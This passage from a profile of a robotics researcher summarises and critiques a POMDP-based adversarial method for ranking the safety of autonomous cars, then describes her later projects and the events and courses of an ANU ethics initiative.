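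In *A POMDP Approach for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars* (2024), Ang and Kurniawati compare the safety of cars that have similar hardware but different driving software. They treat the software as a black box, so the adversary, a pedestrian or another vehicle, must plan without knowing exactly how the car will react. This makes the planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The test starts with a path on which the adversary does not collide with the car, then looks for paths that stay as close as possible to it but end in a collision. If a small deviation causes a crash, the car has little margin for error.

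The Fréchet distance measures how close two paths are. If a person walks one path and a dog walks the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. A car's safety score is the average of these distances over many pairs of safe and colliding paths, and a higher score is better.

The adversary has two aims, to collide and to stay near the safe path. Ang and Kurniawati's planner, Constraint-Aware Tree (CAT), sets a series of limits on how far the adversary may stray from that path, so the designer doesn't have to guess how to weight the two aims in a single reward. At each step, CAT uses the tightest limit that still gives a high enough chance of a collision. CAT needs only one search tree for all the limits, because a path that stays within 2 metres of the safe one also stays within 3.

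They first tested whether CAT could find collisions, using 327 traffic scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. They compared it with STRIVE, a machine-learning method, and ABT, a general POMDP planner that does combine the two aims in one reward.

| Method | Computing time | Scenes with a collision found | Average distance from the safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 373 s per collision path | 142 | 9.9 |
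| ABT, low weight on staying close | 3 s per step | 192 | 8.0 |
| ABT, medium weight | 3 s per step | 179 | 6.9 |
| ABT, high weight | 3 s per step | 146 | 4.2 |
| CAT | 3 s per step | 205 | 7.2 |
| CAT | 9 s per step | 211 | 7.2 |

STRIVE had reported 162 collisions, but in 20 of them the adversary broke traffic rules, for example by driving across a road divider. A typical scene took CAT about eight steps, or less than 30 seconds. ABT's paths were closer to the safe ones than CAT's with the medium and high weights, so Ang and Kurniawati's description of CAT's paths as the closest is not quite right. But ABT found collisions in fewer scenes, and the averages cover different sets of scenes. CAT's clearest advantage is that it finds more collisions without requiring a weight to be tuned.

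The second experiment ranked four driving systems (TCP, TF++, NEAT and AIM) in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scenario a pedestrian crossed the road, and in the other the car had to merge between two vehicles. Each scenario had a wet and a dry version. For comparison, Ang and Kurniawati ran 5,000 simulations with random safe paths for each system and scenario. The systems that crashed less often in those runs got higher safety scores in every scenario.

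The merging results also matched the order on CARLA's public leaderboard, where TCP had the fewest collisions with vehicles per kilometre (0.32) and AIM the most (1.53). The pedestrian results did not match the leaderboard. Ang and Kurniawati suspect this is because heavier traffic on the leaderboard's routes slows the cars down and gives them more time to brake. NEAT was safer around the pedestrian on wet roads than on dry ones because it drove more slowly and braked earlier.

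This kind of assurance would help anyone trying to hold a manufacturer to account. A regulator or consumer group could run the test without access to the company's code and repeat it after every software update. The test could also be public, because the adversary adapts to whatever the car does, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a car to pass than a fixed test would be.

The score only ranks cars against each other, so the best of four dangerous cars would still come first. It also counts a light bump the same as a fatal crash. Averaging can hide the worst case. A car with distances of 0.5 and 9.5 scores 5 and beats a car that scores 4 both times, even though the first car needed hardly any deviation to crash in one of its tests. The evidence so far comes from four systems tested in two simulated scenarios. Even a perfect score would not determine how much risk a company may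 impose on pedestrians or who should be held responsible for a crash.

The work was still under way in December 2025, when Ivan Ang gave a talk at ANU on "user-centric assessment" of robots. Higher Education Whisperer's *Testing the Saftey of Smart Cars* (2025) describes the talk from the point of view of someone who had just bought a cheap car with automatic braking and wondered how well anyone had tested it.

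In her current post, Kurniawati has continued the assurance work more clearly than the work on other people's concerns. SmartSat CRC, which funds her chair, also supported the car study, and her laboratory lists safety assurance among its main subjects. According to the Australian National University (ANU), she leads the university's part of an A$10 million research hub on robots that inspect bridges, oil rigs and other structures, and heads the hub's planning and control theme. These robots face currents, obstructions and incomplete blueprints, but they meet fewer people. ANU lists five current projects under her name, the latest of which run until the end of 2027. Schwartz, who did most of the work on modelling other agents, left for the AI company Imbue in 2025.

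### Talks, lectures and courses

Kurniawati's public talks have been about robotics. On 16 June 2022, when she had recently been on HMI's executive, she gave an online seminar for the University of Sydney. The abstract, in the Australian Centre for Robotics' *Robust Decision-Making in Non-Deterministic and Partially Observable World*, argues that reliable autonomous systems are rare outside carefully structured factories because robots handle uncertainty badly. The talk was to cover recent work on making POMDPs practical, and the abstract mentions neither ethics nor HMI. She also gave a keynote in 2025 at ICRA, a large robotics conference. No HMI event with her as a speaker has been found.

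HMI's events came mostly from its philosophers and social scientists. On 22 and 23 August 2019, two weeks after the launch, it held a workshop on morality and machine intelligence with ANU's 3A Institute. The ten speakers included the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tina Eliassi-Rad and the philosophers Christian List and Fiona Woollard. MINT Lab's *designing moral machine intelligence* also mentions three sold-out public lectures and a conference on ethics in data science planned for 25 to 27 March 2020 in Sydney. Australia closed its borders to most travellers that month because of COVID-19, so the conference may not have gone ahead as planned.

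One of HMI's public lectures covered a problem similar to that of the helicopter co-pilot. David Danks, then a philosopher and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that public discussion concentrates on machines that work independently, while teams of people and machines are becoming normal. According to HMI's notice, *Humanised machines and mechanised humans*, the lecture would cover the biases that arise when human and machine decisions interact, and how to develop machines that people can trust. Both topics would apply to a pilot who trusts a robotic co-pilot too much or ignores it when tired.

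The HMI work closest to Kurniawati's own field was a course for computer science students, probably held in the second half of 2020. Two HMI research fellows, Alban Grastien and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, taught "Advanced Topics on Artificial Intelligence", which covered AI techniques for making decisions under uncertainty and the moral and sociological implications of those decisions. In 2021, three other researchers taught an HMI course on philosophy, AI and society.
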